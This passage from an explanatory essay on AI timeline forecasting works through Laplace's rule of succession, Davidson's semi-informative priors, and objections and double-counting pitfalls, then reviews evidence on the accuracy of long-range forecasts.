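Suppose strong evidence would exist with probability 0.5 if human-level AI were near and 0.1 if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 5. A reader relies on experts who always report strong evidence when it exists, but who mistake weaker evidence for it a fifth of the time when it doesn't. The reader would then hear of strong evidence with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if AI were near, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 if it were not. The likelihood ratio drops to about 2.1, so a reader who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AI was near would raise that to only 35 per cent instead of 56.

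So the founders' record of reading too much into real results still matters to anyone who relies on experts to interpret the evidence.

### Seventy years without success

The inference about difficulty would apply even if no expert had ever made a forecast. Suppose someone knows only that people have tried to build a human-level machine since 1956 and have failed every year. The simplest estimate of next year's chance of success, the share of past years that brought success, can't be right, because it is zero and the same method would rule out anything that has not happened before.

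The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better answer to a similar puzzle, about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule of succession assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, that nobody knows what it is, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The result is the same as if the observer had seen one extra success and one extra failure before the first year. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of success within *m* more years is:

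*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

For 70 failed years and the next ten, the steps are:

1. The chance that the first of the ten years fails is 71/72. For the second year it is 72/73, and so on up to 80/81 for the tenth.
2. Multiplying the ten fractions cancels almost everything and leaves 71/81 as the chance that all ten fail.
3. The chance of success is therefore 10/81, or 12 per cent.

Laplace's rule gives implausibly high chances of success when applied to 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 95 per cent within 20 years. In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, and the rule would have given that prediction an 80 per cent chance of coming true. These figures are too high because the rule starts by treating every yearly chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely, even though ambitious research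 projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

The rule's early predictions also depend on the unit of time chosen, and nothing about AI research gives a reason to prefer one unit over another. The predicted chance of success in the first decade is 91 per cent if one counts in single years, 83 per cent in two-year periods and 99 per cent in months.

### Davidson's lower starting point

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50 per cent. He was forecasting programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, so his target leaves out physical work. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in *N*, the formula becomes:

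*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson preferred an *N* of 300 and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. The next table applies the formula to the decade after 70 years of failure.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first 20 years | Chance in the ten years after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 29% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 5.6% |
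| 1 in 300 | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The 70 failures explain little of why the figures in the last column are low. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of success within a decade was only 3.2 per cent in 1956, and 70 years of failure reduce it to 2.6 per cent. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success within a decade falls from 91 per cent to 12 per cent. The failures should therefore greatly lower the confidence of anyone who shared Simon's optimism, but hardly change the view of someone who expected the work to take centuries. Davidson concluded that the lack of success cannot by itself justify a very low probability for the near future. Anyone who assigns such a probability must have thought from the start that the task was extremely hard.

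Starting out too optimistic can make a forecaster too pessimistic later. In one of Davidson's examples, a person begins with a 20 per cent probability that human-level AI is impossible and otherwise trusts Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success likely, so by 2020, after decades without success, the person should be more than 90 per cent sure that human-level AI is impossible and give it only a 1.6 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. If the same person had begun with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the probability of impossibility would have risen only to 29 per cent, and the chance of success by 2036 would be 6.3 per cent.

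Davidson based the figure of 1 in 300 on several groups of comparable cases. The group he considered most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also looked at how often a technology transforms work and society, and at how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open (about one in 170 gets solved in a given year). He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

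### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which a few dozen people work on AI is a smaller attempt than a year in which tens of thousands do, so Davidson repeated the calculation with two other definitions of a "trial". One was a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years of AI research ever done. The other was a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single system.

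Both definitions raise the estimate because research and computation have grown fast. Davidson assumed that AI research grows by 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research in general. On that assumption, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field.

| What counts as a trial | Central estimate of success by the end of 2036 | Range |
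|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5–9% |
| 1% more research in total | 8% | 2–15% |
| 1% more computation for the largest system | 15% | 2–25% |

He gave the three definitions equal weight, assigned a 10 per cent probability to such AI being impossible, and estimated an 8 per cent chance of it being developed by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent. These figures account for failure only up to 2020. If there was still no such AI at the end of 2025, the central estimate falls to 4.6 per cent.

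Training computation has since grown much faster than that estimate assumed. In Davidson's central case, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $1 billion, at a hundredth of the 2020 price per operation. That run would use about 22,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, the largest model of 2020. The largest runs of 2025 had already used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3, so roughly three-quarters of the expected doublings took place in a third of the time. Developers have therefore completed many more failed trials than Davidson expected by now, but if the growth continues, they will also run many more new trials before 2036.

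When to start counting is also a matter of judgement. Davidson usually started in 1956, but he gave some weight to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. If the founders' machines were far too weak, their failures are little evidence of how hard the problem is on an adequate machine. Starting in 2000 raises the chance of success in the next ten years from 2.6 to 3.0 per cent if the first-year chance is 1 in 300, and from 5.6 to 7.4 per cent if it is 1 in 100.

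### Objections to the model

The most obvious objection is to the assumption of a constant chance of success. In the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online guide to Davidson's work, one critic argued that thousands of ancient Greek inventors working for centuries would never have made an electric light bulb. The critic said the chance was zero until people understood electricity, and rose steeply once they had the right materials. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison tried thousands of plant fibres for his filament, each with much the same chance of working. The critic answered that Edison's trials were only a short period at the end of nearly a century of work on the bulb.

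The critic's description of how inventions happen is better. Davidson partly anticipated the point by testing models in which researchers must complete several separate steps, so success is very unlikely at first and becomes more likely later. After about 50 years, the yearly chance of success in these models was within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided that both gave the same chance over the first century. The estimates were this close because the models contain no information about how many steps remain, and there may be only one.

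That also makes the result less informative about the present, because people do know something about the missing steps. If exactly two independent problems remain, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being solved by 2036 (the figure Laplace's rule gave in 2020), the chance of solving both is 4 per cent. For three problems it is 0.8 per cent. But if today's methods need only more computation, the chance could be far higher than any figure in Davidson's table.

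Davidson deliberately left out knowledge such as the existence of language models. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly figures for research and computation, plus the news that nobody had succeeded yet. The 4.6 per cent is therefore a starting point that can be updated with Bayes' rule. Direct evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise it to 19 per cent, and a separate expert announcement with a ratio of 1.8 would then raise it to 30 per cent. Reaching an even chance from 4.6 per cent would take evidence with a combined ratio of about 21.

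Other critics thought Davidson too pessimistic. When Open Philanthropy announced the work on an online forum, a commenter defended Laplace's rule, pointing out that the choice of days or years hardly affects predictions made after decades of failure, and that the rule gives about a 10 per cent chance of success by 2036 if success before 2028 is ruled out. Davidson agreed about the units, but observed that they stop mattering only after the rule has given success a high probability and success has not come. A rule that was badly wrong for decades is a poor guide even if its current forecast sounds sensible.

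### Counting one failure several times

The same commenter suspected that Davidson was "updating twice" on the same failures. He had chosen a low first-year chance because human-level AI is a highly ambitious goal, then lowered it further for the years of failure. But people may call the goal highly ambitious only because nobody has reached it. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, since such a machine would automate nearly all labour. But he admitted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his choice and made his range too conservative.

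People can even more easily count a failure twice when they combine the inferences about difficulty and testimony. Suppose 70 years without success have already lowered someone's odds from 1 to 2 to 1 to 4, as in the earlier example. That person then recalls that Simon's deadline passed in 1980 with no such machine, and halves the odds again. This is a mistake, because the 70 years already include 1980. The new information is that Simon made the forecast, which affects only how much to trust an announcement. With a likelihood ratio of 1.8 for the announcement, the correct probability is still 31 per cent, but the extra halving would reduce it to 18 per cent.

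A doubter can also exaggerate the record by treating the founders' failed forecasts as independent evidence. Suppose someone thinks AI experts are equally likely to be careful, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1, or rash, with a rate of 0.5. One false alarm makes "rash" five times as likely as "careful", and seven independent ones would make it 78,125 times as likely. But the founders' seven forecasts came from only three people, which reduces the figure to 125 at most. Those three were not independent either, since they were all impressed by the same small set of early programs, and in 1961 Minsky said he believed that Simon and his colleagues shared his view. If their forecasts failed because of one shared mistake, the figure is closer to five.

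The same discount applies to people who now say that human-level AI is near. Three independent announcements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would raise confidence in that claim from 20 to 59 per cent. If all three speakers rely on the same charts, the second and third announcements add nothing to the first, which alone would raise confidence to 31 per cent.

### What other long-range forecasts can teach

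A much larger set of old forecasts about many subjects might show how far to trust predictions made decades ahead. Muehlhauser looked for such a set and reported in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasts for ten or more years ahead.

Many of the early predictions are too vague to score. The "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" predicted in 1964 for the year 2000 could mean a chess computer or a machine that can do any intellectual work. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge, because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90.

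It is also hard to tell whether a forecast was difficult. A correct prediction that the world's population will grow shows little skill. Measuring skill requires comparing the forecasts with those of a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, on the same questions. Most old studies include no such comparison, and the forecasters often had little reason to be accurate because nobody planned to check their forecasts.

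Open Philanthropy paid for a new study that aimed to score at least 400 long-range forecasts. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which caused new problems. For example, a 1978 forecast was that 55.2 per cent of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was close, at 58.5 per cent, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55 per cent in 1985.

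The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic experts avoids most of these faults. The experts' scores declined less on longer forecasts than people imply when they cite the study as proof that expert predictions become little better than chance after five years. On forecasts for one or two years ahead, the experts' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. On longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years, the gap was about 16 points. The experts' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones fell somewhat more, from explaining about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes to about 13 per cent.

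Even these results are of limited use for AI timelines. When Tetlock published them in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Most of the questions were about things that had happened many times before, such as a governing party losing its majority, so an expert could start from how often they usually happen. An expert predicting the invention of a human-level machine has no such frequency to start from.
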